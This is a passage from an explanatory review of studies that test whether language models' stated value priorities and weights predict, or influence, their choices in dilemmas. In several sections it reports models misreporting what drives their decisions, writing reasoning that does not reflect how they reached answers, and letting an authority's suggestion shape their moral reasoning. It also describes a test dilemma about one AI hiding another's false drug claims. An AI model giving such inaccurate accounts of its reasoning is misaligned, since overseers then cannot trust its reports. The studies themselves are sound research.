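Asking for numbers did not identify the driver any better. In a new conversation, the models scored each attribute from 0 (no impact) to 1 (fully decisive), and the attribute with the highest score matched the driver 61.3% of the time. The researchers also assigned each attribute's score to the option that was better on that attribute, then totaled the scores for each option. The option with the higher total matched the regression's predicted choice 76.7% of the time. That is a modest result, because there are only two options and even equal weights predict most choices.

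The scores also show the familiar confusion between an attribute's importance and its effect on the choice. If two drugs are equally safe, safety should score 0. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B without reasoning, and Ministral with reasoning, gave tied attributes a positive score nearly 90% of the time. With reasoning, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B almost never did.

The scores were more repeatable than the named attributes but no closer to what drove the choices. An evaluator who checked only repeatability would therefore have preferred the scores without good reason.

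Small models can be much worse at reporting what drives their choices. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (2025), the importance that Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to each feature had correlations of −0.54 and −0.34 with the feature's actual effect on their predictions. Across the models in that study, stated rankings matched the statistical patterns in the data more closely than the models' behaviour did. This suggests that models sometimes report what ought to matter instead of what they use. Moral questions may produce the same kind of answer, because training data contains many accounts of what a good decision-maker should care about.

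### How good is the estimate of the driver?

Freedman and Toni call the driver a reconstruction, and some of the 39% mismatch comes from the reconstruction itself. They define the driver by the option that the regression predicts. For 19.6% of answers, that prediction is wrong, so the driver favours an option that the model rejected. If models only name attributes that favour their actual choice, they cannot name the driver in those cases. They would then have named it in about 76% of the cases that the regression predicted correctly (0.610/0.804).

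Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the top two contributions were nearly equal. If safety contributes 1.01 and efficacy 1.00, for example, naming efficacy is hardly a mistake. This analysis took the driver from the option the model actually chose. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time when the top two contributions were most similar and 11.0% when they were furthest apart.

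Some of the matches were easy too. If the three levels are equally common, each option has only one attribute in its favour in about a quarter of the problems. In those problems, a model can match by naming the only advantage of the option it chose.

The exact regression formula made little difference. Two more flexible versions picked the same driver as the original about 93% and 96% of the time. As a stronger check, the researchers took 314 cases in which the named attribute and the driver differed, and tested whether removing either one changed the choice. Removing the driver changed it in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Some of these changes were probably chance, because the models often gave different answers to rearranged versions of the same problem. But the gap suggests that the driver was usually the better guide to what the models relied on.

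Researchers can also test a stated reason without fitting any weights. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) asks models for their top three factors and then intervenes on each one. A factor is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the answer, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it while removing the other information preserves the answer. A factor can be sufficient without being necessary, as when either of two reasons would be enough for a choice.

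Moral decisions add another source of error, because someone has to judge how far each option serves each value. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin et al., 2026) estimated the weights that 12 models gave to four values of medical ethics: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Each model answered 50 clinical dilemmas ten times. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. The benchmark labels the hold +1 (promotes) for doing good and avoiding harm, and −1 (violates) for respecting the patient's wishes and justice, with 0 reserved for neutral effects. The regression uses these labels in place of square feet and decibels.

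Eight physicians then labelled the cases again, with two or three judging each one. They agreed with each other on 59.0% of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether an option affected a value at all. When the researchers used the new labels to refit the weights to the same model choices, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for two. A model that reported its priorities correctly could therefore look wrong because of how someone labelled the cases. The new labels had less effect on comparisons between models, and mostly the same models remained closest to the physicians' priorities.

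### When is a weighted sum the wrong description?

All these regressions assume that the model behaves as if it adds up the considerations. That assumption holds well in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, where Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 172,800 pairings of freelancers with projects on a 10-point scale. A weighted sum of the freelancers' attributes explained 90% of the variation in the scores. A more flexible method that could capture interactions between attributes explained only slightly more, 93%.

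The largest penalty was 2.25 points, for having too little experience. A freelancer with no track record on the platform lost about 1.2 points, one with unrelated technical skills lost 0.7, and one who wanted to work remotely on an on-site project lost 0.5. These weights describe how the faults trade off, since the three smaller penalties total about 2.4 points and together outweigh too little experience.

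The researchers warn that the regression summarises average effects and doesn't show that the model adds anything up internally. The weights also depended on the task, with skills and personal characteristics such as gender and ethnicity counting for more when the model ranked freelancers side by side. The researchers never asked the model for its weights, so the study can't show whether it would have reported them correctly.

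Weights work less well for a decision-maker with strict priorities, who compares options on the most important consideration and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Philosophers call this a *lexicographic* ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, putting "azure" before "bad" regardless of the later letters.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found similar choices when models decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other differences. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

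The 289 people in the comparison also tended to put age before drinking, but they were more flexible than the models. They might choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Models mostly agreed with people on age or drinking alone, so the disagreement was in how models and people combined the two.

A weighted sum can still reproduce these choices. If age has a weight of 4, drinking 2 and health 1, the younger patient always scores higher, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. But a weight of 400 for age would fit equally well. If the weights must add up to 1, any weight above 0.50 for age gives the same choices, so a model that reported 0.51 and one that reported 0.99 would be equally accurate. An ordinary logistic regression has no best answer here either, because raising the weight for age always improves the fit. Researchers usually add a rule that favours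 smaller weights, so the number they get depends partly on that rule.

The kidney choices don't establish that the priorities are strict, because every age difference in this experiment was 40 years. A model could reasonably let 40 years outweigh a history of skin cancer without letting one year do so. Researchers could test this by shrinking the gap to 20 years, then five, then one. If the choice flips at some point, the model is trading age against health at some rate, and a weight can describe it. If the model still picks a patient aged 50 over a healthier patient aged 51, no ordinary weight can describe its choices. Philosophers have often criticised strict priorities because they let the smallest difference in one value override everything else. But some people refuse to trade certain values, so a model that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake.

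In the hiring study, Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for freelancers were close to a weighted sum, but in the kidney study its choices between patients followed a single attribute. The tasks differ in format as well as subject, so the contrast may not come from the moral stakes. Still, evidence that a model's judgments are additive in one domain doesn't show that they are additive in another. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* reports a less extreme departure from a simple sum, in which moral judgments include extra credit for outstanding virtue.

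The kidney and clinical studies concern moral decisions, but neither asked the models to state their weights. The studies that did ask used products, software and policies described by a few well-defined attributes. The best evidence that models can report weights comes from choices that were designed to follow a weighted sum. The invented shoppers in *Self-Interpretability* always chose the option with the higher total. A moral version could train a model on the choices of invented judges with random weights for honesty, loyalty and avoiding harm, then ask the model for those weights, but the researchers would first have to get people to agree on how honest each option is.

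## Do stated value priorities predict choices in dilemmas?

Weights for an apartment's size and noise apply only to choosing an apartment, but a model's stated priority of truthfulness over privacy should hold wherever the two conflict, including in medicine, teaching and research. Researchers test such general priorities by prompting a model to rank values in the abstract, then comparing that ranking with one computed from its choices in dilemmas.

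### From choices to a ranking of values

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LitmusValues, a test built around 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity, taken from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test's 3,000 dilemmas, in which an AI system must choose between two actions, and listed the values that support each action. In one, an AI discovers that another AI is overstating how well an experimental drug works. Truthfulness supports reporting this, while the values that support helping to hide it are collaboration with the other AI and protection of terminally ill children who will die without the drug.

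If a model reports the problem, that choice counts as a win for truthfulness over collaboration and protection. Chiu and colleagues use thousands of these wins and losses to rank the values from 1 to 16 by Elo rating, a chess system that other researchers used to rate moral acts.

This ranking shows which values tend to support the actions a model chooses, but a value can rank high just because it often supports the same action as another value. Suppose privacy and truthfulness support the same action in 80 dilemmas and opposite actions in 20. If a model always picks the truthful action, privacy gets 80 wins and 20 losses even though it had no effect on the choices. A regression could separate the two values in a way that counting wins can't. Some values also appear on both sides of a dilemma. In one dilemma, an AI can either downplay the risks of a system that provides healthcare or report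 them accurately. The labels count downplaying the risks as care and protection, and reporting them as protection, professionalism and truthfulness, so protection gets both a win and a loss whichever action the model picks.

The ranking also depends on how much of each value is at stake. If the dilemmas mostly involve serious invasions of privacy and minor failures of care, the model will often choose privacy, even if it considers care more important in general. The distinction between importance ratings and swing weights therefore applies here too, across 3,000 cases.

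### Fourteenth when asked, first in the dilemmas

To get the stated ranking, Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,200 questions that covered every pair of values in both orders and five wordings, such as "Which is more important to uphold?" They compared this ranking with the one revealed by the models' choices in dilemmas, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked and first in their choices.

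With only 16 values, unrelated rankings will often have correlations of this size, so the result suggests that the models' stated priorities have little relation to their choices, not that the two are opposed. Misunderstood words don't explain this, because the stated rankings hardly changed when the researchers added a definition of each value, and the correlations with the choices were −0.118 and −0.279.

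The revealed rankings were also more consistent, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| | Stated rankings, across five wordings | Revealed rankings, across five contexts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.692 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.550 | 0.762 |

The two columns measure different things, since one comes from varying the wording of a question and the other from varying the setting of the dilemmas, such as healthcare or education. But noise in the rankings can't explain the missing correlation. Even if we treat these figures as reliabilities, noise would limit the correlation to about 0.65 for either model, far above what Chiu and colleagues found.

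The revealed rankings correlate with some behaviour elsewhere. Across 28 models, those with a higher rating for privacy did better on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist harmful requests (a correlation of 0.51), and those with a higher rating for care did worse (−0.48). Six of the 16 values had statistically significant correlations with HarmBench scores, compared with about one expected by chance. These are comparisons between models, so a developer's general approach to safety training could explain both the ratings and the HarmBench scores.

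### What happens when a model may answer "it depends"

Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, objected in a blog post that Chiu and colleagues had compared stated and revealed rankings for only two models. *Mind the Gap* compares them for 24, and lets models answer that two values or actions are equal or that the choice depends on the situation, as well as choosing one. These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers to the general questions. Qwen-3-8B, for example, mostly answered that it depended.

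The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings, which changed the results a great deal:

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

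The first two rows use the same dilemma choices, so the improvement must come from the general questions. A model may have a clear preference between truthfulness and creativity but none between justice and privacy. If it has to choose anyway, something irrelevant, such as which value comes first, may settle the answer and add noise to the ranking. Allowing neutral answers removes that noise. The wording may also have helped, because the version with neutral answers is about which value should take priority when the two conflict, while some of Chiu and colleagues' questions are only about which is more important.

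The low correlations in the bottom row are harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas. If a model is neutral in 95% of 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 choices remain to rank 16 values, and those 150 may be unusual cases. A correlation near zero could mean that the model's priorities don't predict its choices, or that it made too few choices to tell.

For Llama 3.1 405B, at least, much of the original gap came from forcing the model to state priorities it would not have volunteered. This is a measurable case of the general objection to forced choice. In the middle row, stated priorities also tended to match choices more closely in more capable models (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models), while the forced-choice results showed no such trend. Volunteered priorities may therefore help predict choices, but many models volunteer few of them.

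### Principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific cases, without ranking values. The researchers wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as moral dilemmas, financial risk and fairness, asked each in ten paraphrases, and paired it with several concrete scenarios. They measured deviation as the difference between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about 36 percentage points. For moral dilemmas alone, it was 0.241 for GPT-4.1 and 0.423 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because, on average, 84% of the model's answers to the general questions were neutral.

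Chance accounts for part of these figures, since an absolute difference can't be negative. Comparing ten random answers to a general question with ten random choices would give an average deviation of about 0.18.

Some deviations are also reasonable. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. When swerving would kill two people, it chose not to. Gu and colleagues describe this as a switch from a utilitarian principle to a deontological one, because the model explained that swerving would actively harm two people who were not otherwise at risk. But someone with a consistent exchange rate of at least three lives saved for each life taken would give the same three answers.

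Nottingham calls some of the prompts dubious for other reasons. In one, the model answers whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, then fills a blank in a sentence about a nurse or an engineer with "she" or "he". It has no neutral option, even if it answered that models should avoid stereotypes.

### Self-description without dilemmas

Contreras asked 25 models to rate their own habits in a questionnaire study that used neither dilemmas nor value labels. Each model also answered 20 everyday requests five times, producing 2,500 responses in total. A group of 151 people rated a sample of these responses for five traits, including caution, boldness and wordiness, and three language models rated all 2,500.

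People and the model judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models behaved (an average correlation of .51), so the models did differ, but their self-ratings mostly didn't reflect those differences. Even after correction for measurement error, the correlation between self-ratings and people's ratings was between −.18 and .26 for four of the five traits. People rated caution more reliably than any other trait, yet its correlation with the self-ratings was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick's self-rating for caution was slightly below the average model's, while people rated it as much more cautious than average. Self-ratings matched people's ratings best for wordiness, but even there they barely predicted how many words a model wrote (.12).

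Checking self-ratings against another model's judgment could hide this problem. For a trait covering adapting to the user and engaging with the request, self-ratings correlated at .53 with model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's.

The study tests whether models that call themselves cautious are more cautious than other models, a comparison that is hard for a model to make because it can't observe the others. LitmusValues tests only whether a model ranks its own values correctly. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, just as someone can know that they care more about honesty than about adventure without knowing whether they are more honest than their neighbours.

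### Why don't the rankings match?

A model's stated priorities may be inaccurate, or they may be accurate but too general to settle particular cases. The researchers may also have attached the wrong values to the actions, which would make the ranking inferred from the model's choices wrong.

Contreras's results support the misreporting explanation, as does Freedman and Toni's finding that the attribute a model named as decisive matched the estimated driver only 61% of the time. Gu and colleagues give an example. GPT-4.1, playing an attractive man called Peter, chose a very attractive partner over one who earned more. Playing Kate, who had the same looks and income, it chose the higher earner. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and stability and never mentioned gender, which was what had changed.

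*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether models' advice matched the values they stated for that specific case. For each request for advice, a model said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values. It then wrote the advice, and another model identified the values in it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4o scored 0.45, compared with 0.30 for random labels. The other three models did about as well. Asking the models to reason first lowered the score for three of the four, including GPT-4o, and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. An earlier study, *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), reported match rates mostly below 0.25 for GPT-3.5-turbo and as high as 0.653 for GPT-4o-mini.

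The models in Rakshit and colleagues' study stated their values for the same case they then advised on, so overly general priorities can't explain the mismatch. Some of the mismatch comes from the measurement. The model that identified values agreed only moderately well with human annotators (a kappa of about 0.62, where 1 is perfect). Advice that didn't mention a value was also counted as neutral towards it, so a model that said it would encourage benevolence would be scored as neutral if its three sentences of advice only discussed a tax form.

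There is also good evidence that priorities depend on the case. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their decisions in concrete conflicts. Tradition and benevolence gained priority in the decisions of all ten models, while conformity lost priority in nine. Random errors in the questionnaire answers would not shift the models in the same direction, though a shared tendency in how they describe themselves could. The researchers then presented the conflicts as emergencies that required an immediate choice and allowed no compromise. Security now gained priority in all ten models, and tradition lost priority in nine. Errors in self-description can't explain this second change, because both sets of priorities came from decisions.

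The revealed rankings in LitmusValues vary with the case too. When Chiu and colleagues separated values concerning humans from values concerning other AI systems, justice ranked 6.9 places higher for humans on average, and truthfulness ranked 3.8 places higher for AI systems. Asking a model whether justice or truthfulness matters more doesn't specify which kind of case is meant.

People's general values don't predict their choices well either. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) had ten models and 47 people complete a values questionnaire and choose among actions in scenarios based on Reddit posts. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. In another study, people were far more accurate when they reported how much they had cared about kitchens and traffic in a set of rental homes, with an average correlation of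 at least 0.80. The studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a general value is a poor guide to a specific choice, even for people who know themselves fairly well.

Mislabelled actions are a bigger problem in some studies than in others. Huang and colleagues had models write each action to express a particular value. Experts could pick out the intended action 91.3% of the time and models 88.7%, so mislabelling probably explains little of the gap in that study. However, the ten models chose almost identically, and their average profile of choices correlated at 0.99 with people's. The actions written for some values may have been better advice, in which case the choices are weak evidence of anyone's values.

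In LitmusValues, the dilemmas were written first and labeled with values afterward. Two annotators checked 150 of them and gave the listed values an average of 4.25 out of 5 for how well they supported the action. This shows that the labels were plausible, but not that those values determined the model's choice. In one dilemma, an AI that grades creative writing finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay, and its instructions cover only technique. Chiu and colleagues interpret a decision not to report it as putting privacy above care, but the model may just be following its instructions. Wasson and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they did not check whether models saw the same moral principles in their descriptions as people did. One way to get labels that fit the cases better is to identify the values behind each option before building the list of values, as *Growth First, Care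 Second?* (2026) does with Reddit dilemmas.

*Mind the Gap* also reports an experiment designed to close the gap between models' stated rankings and their choices. The instructions gave each model the ranking it had volunteered and told it to work out which values supported each action, then choose the action with the highest-ranked value. If a model followed this rule and agreed with the labels, its choices should have matched its stated ranking much more closely. The correlation rarely improved, and for the Claude models it consistently fell. Either the models didn't follow the rule, or they saw different values in the actions than the labels listed.

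Researchers could find out why a model's general ranking of values fails to predict its choices by asking the model, in separate conversations, what values each action serves, which of those values should count most in this dilemma, and what it would do. If the general ranking predicts the choices once the model's own labels replace the researchers', the original labels caused the failure. If only the priorities stated for each dilemma predict the choices, the ranking was too general. If neither does, the model is probably misreporting its priorities. The separate conversations matter because a model that can see its earlier answers may choose an action just to agree with them.

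Forced answers and overly general questions seem to explain more of the original LitmusValues gap than misreporting does. Llama 3.1 405B's volunteered priorities correlated at about 0.7 with its choices, which would be surprising if the model had little access to its own priorities. The evidence for misreporting is stronger for habits such as caution, where self-ratings barely matched behaviour and neither dilemmas nor value labels could explain the mismatch.

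## Do the numbers influence what the model does?

A value weight can predict a model's choices without affecting them. To test for influence, researchers have to change the number, or whatever it stands for inside the model, and see whether the choices change.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

The seven models in Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment did not try harder for prizes they preferred, although people usually do. The models' fitted utilities still predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. These utilities came from forced choices between political policies, or between numbers of lives saved in different religions, countries or animal species. The models included DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

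The experiment used four writing tasks, including essays and reports on technical incidents, because models do better on them when they try harder. Standard tests of science, mathematics and coding were unsuitable because telling models to try as hard as possible did not raise their scores. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other models then compared the two entries without seeing the offers.

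Excluding ties, the win rate for the preferred outcome was 51.2% (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger gaps in utility didn't reliably raise the win rate, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons a tie, so even a win rate of 53.6% would be a small effect.

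The direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons and helped reliably in 25 of the 28 combinations. Both prompts in that test offered healthcare at a children's hospital. Entries written with the appeal were longer and used rarer words, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. This makes the appeal an imperfect comparison for an incentive, since it directly instructs the model to write an impressive essay, while the offer only gives the model a reason to write one.

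The models may also not have believed the offer, since a sponsor has little obvious reason to save 1,000 lives in return for a good incident report. Zhou and Ackerman respond with a version in which winning would fund something harmful. After they removed refusals, those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written from prompts that named no outcome, so the models did react to the promised outcome. But developers train models to resist anything that looks harmful, and that training could make the writing worse whether or not a model believed the offer.

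Another possibility is that a well-trained assistant does equally careful work whatever it stands to gain. Its preferences could then affect what it recommends without affecting how well it writes. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The writing experiment is good evidence against treating fitted utilities as desires that motivate a model in general, but much weaker evidence about choices, such as which programme a charity should fund.

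### What happens when someone edits a written score?

The numbers' influence is easier to test when the model writes them before it decides. In the earlier example, the weights and scores favoured Option A by 5.9 to 5.6. A researcher could stop the model at that point, lower the weight of honesty from 0.50 to 0.40, raise the weight of avoiding harm from 0.30 to 0.40, and let the model continue. Option B would then win by 6.0 to 5.4. If the model still recommended A, the written weights would not have determined its decision.

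No published study appears to have tried this with moral weights or scores. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on 12 models, using notes about other subjects. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements, each worth a set number of points, as true or false, and then gives the total. The researchers changed some of the marks and asked for the grade again. In the other tasks, the model checks a claim by answering yes/no questions, checks a statement against a table by writing a query, or predicts a short program's output by listing its steps. Each edit implied exactly one correct decision.

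The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Decision matched the model's own notes | Decision matched the edited notes |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 83% |
| Checking claims | 45% | 12% |
| Checking statements against a table | 66% | 77% |
| Predicting a program's output | 74% | 17% |

Somov and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the model's skill at coding. A capable model can work out the output from the program itself and ignore the edited steps. It can't do this when grading, because it has to add up the points. A moral dilemma is probably more like the program, since the model has the whole story and can form a view without adding anything up. If so, better models might be more likely to ignore their own moral scores.

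A model that finds a false step in its notes has good reason to ignore it and go back to the program. To check whether this explained the failures, the researchers told two models that someone might have altered the notes and that the notes should take priority anyway. With the most forceful instruction, the share of cases in which Qwen3 8B followed its notes both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% for grading but fell from 31% to 21% for checking claims. Training the model to follow edited notes brought the share to 73% for grading but only 29% for checking claims.

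In another test, models passed their notes to a separate tool that computed the decision. This nearly eliminated the difference between edited and unedited notes, which suggests that many of the failures came from difficulty with the calculation. But it made the task much easier, because the models only had to copy their notes and no longer made the decision.

If a model followed an edited moral score, that would not prove that it normally relies on its scores, because models can also drift towards any number they see. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, researchers showed the judges a random score, always below the pass mark, and presented it as a genuine earlier score. An experiment on moral scores would therefore need a control. For example, researchers could raise the weight of a consideration on which both options score the same and shrink the other weights in proportion.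 This would not change which option is better, so a model that uses the weights properly should not change its recommendation.

The closest moral experiment, in *MoReBench* (2025), replaced arguments instead of numbers. It swapped three models' reasoning on 30 dilemmas for arguments by human experts. Arguments for the opposite action changed a model's choice 80.7% to 92.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 10% for arguments supporting the action it had already chosen. Text that comes before a moral decision can clearly influence it, and *MoReBench* concludes that models' moral reasoning is probably faithful, meaning that it reflects what produces their answers.

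That conclusion goes too far. The experts' instructions called for a clear recommendation, so the models could have adopted it without weighing the argument. Even if an inserted argument is persuasive, the model's own reasoning may still be a justification for a choice it was going to make anyway.

### Reasons that fit the answer

To test whether a model's reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers can hide a cue in the question, such as a hint at one of the answers, and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Chen and colleagues extended the work in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which summarises their findings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 routinely wrote reasoning that did not reflect how the models had reached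 their answers.

This seems harder to detect on moral questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined how models reason when the prompt says an authority or a majority favours a particular answer. On factual questions, 34.8% of the classified responses reasoned their way to the correct answer and then gave the suggested one, a contradiction a careful reader could spot. On moral questions, only 16.0% did. In 81.6%, the suggestion had shaped the reasoning, so the text never reached a different conclusion.

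Any weights in such reasoning would probably shift too. If a manager tells the model that hiding the mistake is right, the model might give loyalty 0.50 and honesty 0.20, and recommend hiding it. The weights would fit the recommendation, but the manager's opinion would have produced both, and checking only the arithmetic would not reveal this.

### Are there utilities inside the model?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tried to predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the outcome's description. They used *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a quantity from activations. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and the researchers take this as evidence that larger models represent utilities internally.

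A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. A language model needs to represent roughly how good or bad an event is to continue a story about a famine or a lottery win. A probe could pick up that general representation, which would correlate closely with the fitted utilities even if the choices depended on something else.

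*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) gives a clear example of models containing information that they don't use well. On LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers, the judges' verdicts matched the reference labels 48.3% of the time on average, which is about chance. Probes trained on the same judges' activations matched the labels 84.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the probes themselves, which can learn to combine information in a way the judge never does.

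Probes can also mislead about where a decision forms. When the researchers edited the activations of 41 judges, the verdict first flipped a median of 58% of the way through the model's layers, earlier than probes could first read it.

Better evidence that a model uses a quantity comes from *steering*, in which researchers add a chosen pattern to the model's activations and watch what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a model's confidence in its answers in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered factual questions and could decline any of them. The researchers averaged its activations on 25 questions where it was confident and on 25 where it was not, and took the difference. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they subtracted this pattern at full strength and 7.0% when they added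 it.

The pattern probably includes some inclination to decline as well as confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues selected the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in declining. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence from declining to answering accounts for 67.1% of the effect, and a change in how readily the model declines at a given level of confidence accounts for 26.2%.

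The study also asked four models to state their confidence on a ten-step scale, in a separate step before they had the option to decline. These ratings predicted which questions each model later declined, and added information beyond the probabilities it had assigned to the answers. In Contreras's study, by contrast, self-ratings of caution barely matched behaviour. Stated numbers are therefore not always decorative, though confidence may be easier to report than a moral priority because it concerns one answer the model has just given.

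Steering can change moral choices too. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) derived a pattern from prompts that contained a history of moral conduct, then applied it to decisions without changing the wording of those decisions. The probability of choosing the moral action rose by up to 17.1 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and fell by up to 16.4 in Gemma 2 9B. The shift was statistically significant in 14 of 16 combinations of model and steering direction. Scores on general benchmarks fell by 0.92% on average at the standard strength, so the steering did not simply damage the models.

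Something inside these models therefore influences moral choices, but it is a general leaning towards or away from moral conduct, not a utility for each outcome or a weight for each value. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to weights by finding a separate pattern for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory and steering with it. Researchers could add the pattern for loyalty, then ask the model for its value weights in one conversation and have it choose between options in another. If both the stated weight for loyalty and the choices changed, they would probably have a common cause inside the model. If only the choices changed, the stated weight would come from something else.

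### Letting a formula decide

Developers can avoid the problem by taking the final decision away from the model. The model judges the options on each consideration, and a program combines those judgments using explicit weights. Anyone can then calculate how changing a weight affects the result.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested such a system on 50,013 pairs of answers to general questions. For each pair, 21 model judges said which answer was better overall and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers fitted one weight per attribute to reference labels, most of them human preferences, and computed new verdicts from the judges' attribute judgments. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of the gain came from one benchmark with obvious differences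 in style. The improvement on the other 16 sources averaged 3.99 percentage points.

A written instruction gives much less control. Cao and colleagues also gave four judges a list of the six most influential attributes and let them produce their own verdicts. Agreement with the labels improved for all four, but for Qwen3.5-4B, the weights that best described its new verdicts were further from the target than before. A developer who saw only the better agreement might have assumed that the judge had adopted the intended priorities.

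When a formula decides, its weights necessarily matter, but they can still be bad. These weights came from labels that are inconsistent about what makes a good answer. Longer answers, for example, tended to win in one dataset and lose in another. For moral decisions, someone would have to choose whose judgments to fit, or set the weights directly and adjust them for how much the options differ. A single set of weights also can't represent someone who thinks loyalty matters more between friends than between colleagues, or who refuses to trade certain values at all.

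The attribute judgments also need checking. When two judges disagreed about which answer was better overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure covers only judgments that stayed the same when the answers swapped places, and it excludes two judges with a severe position bias. Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that mattered most, at 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. Judges can also agree and all be wrong, especially if they learned from similar data.

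Comparisons also lose information that scores keep. In the running example, Option A is more honest, while Option B is less harmful and more loyal. If the program receives only which option is ahead on each consideration, the two tie, because A gets 0.50 and B gets 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Using scores would break the tie, but the result would then depend on whether the model's honesty score of 8 was accurate.

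The model's own priorities can also influence these judgments. If it already favours telling the client, it may lower its harm rating for that option, much as some models in the study by Cho and colleagues gave worse grammar scores to sentences about immoral acts. The model's preference would then affect the result even though the program applied the official weights exactly. To check for this, one model could judge only the honesty of each option and another only the harm, with each seeing just the facts it needs.
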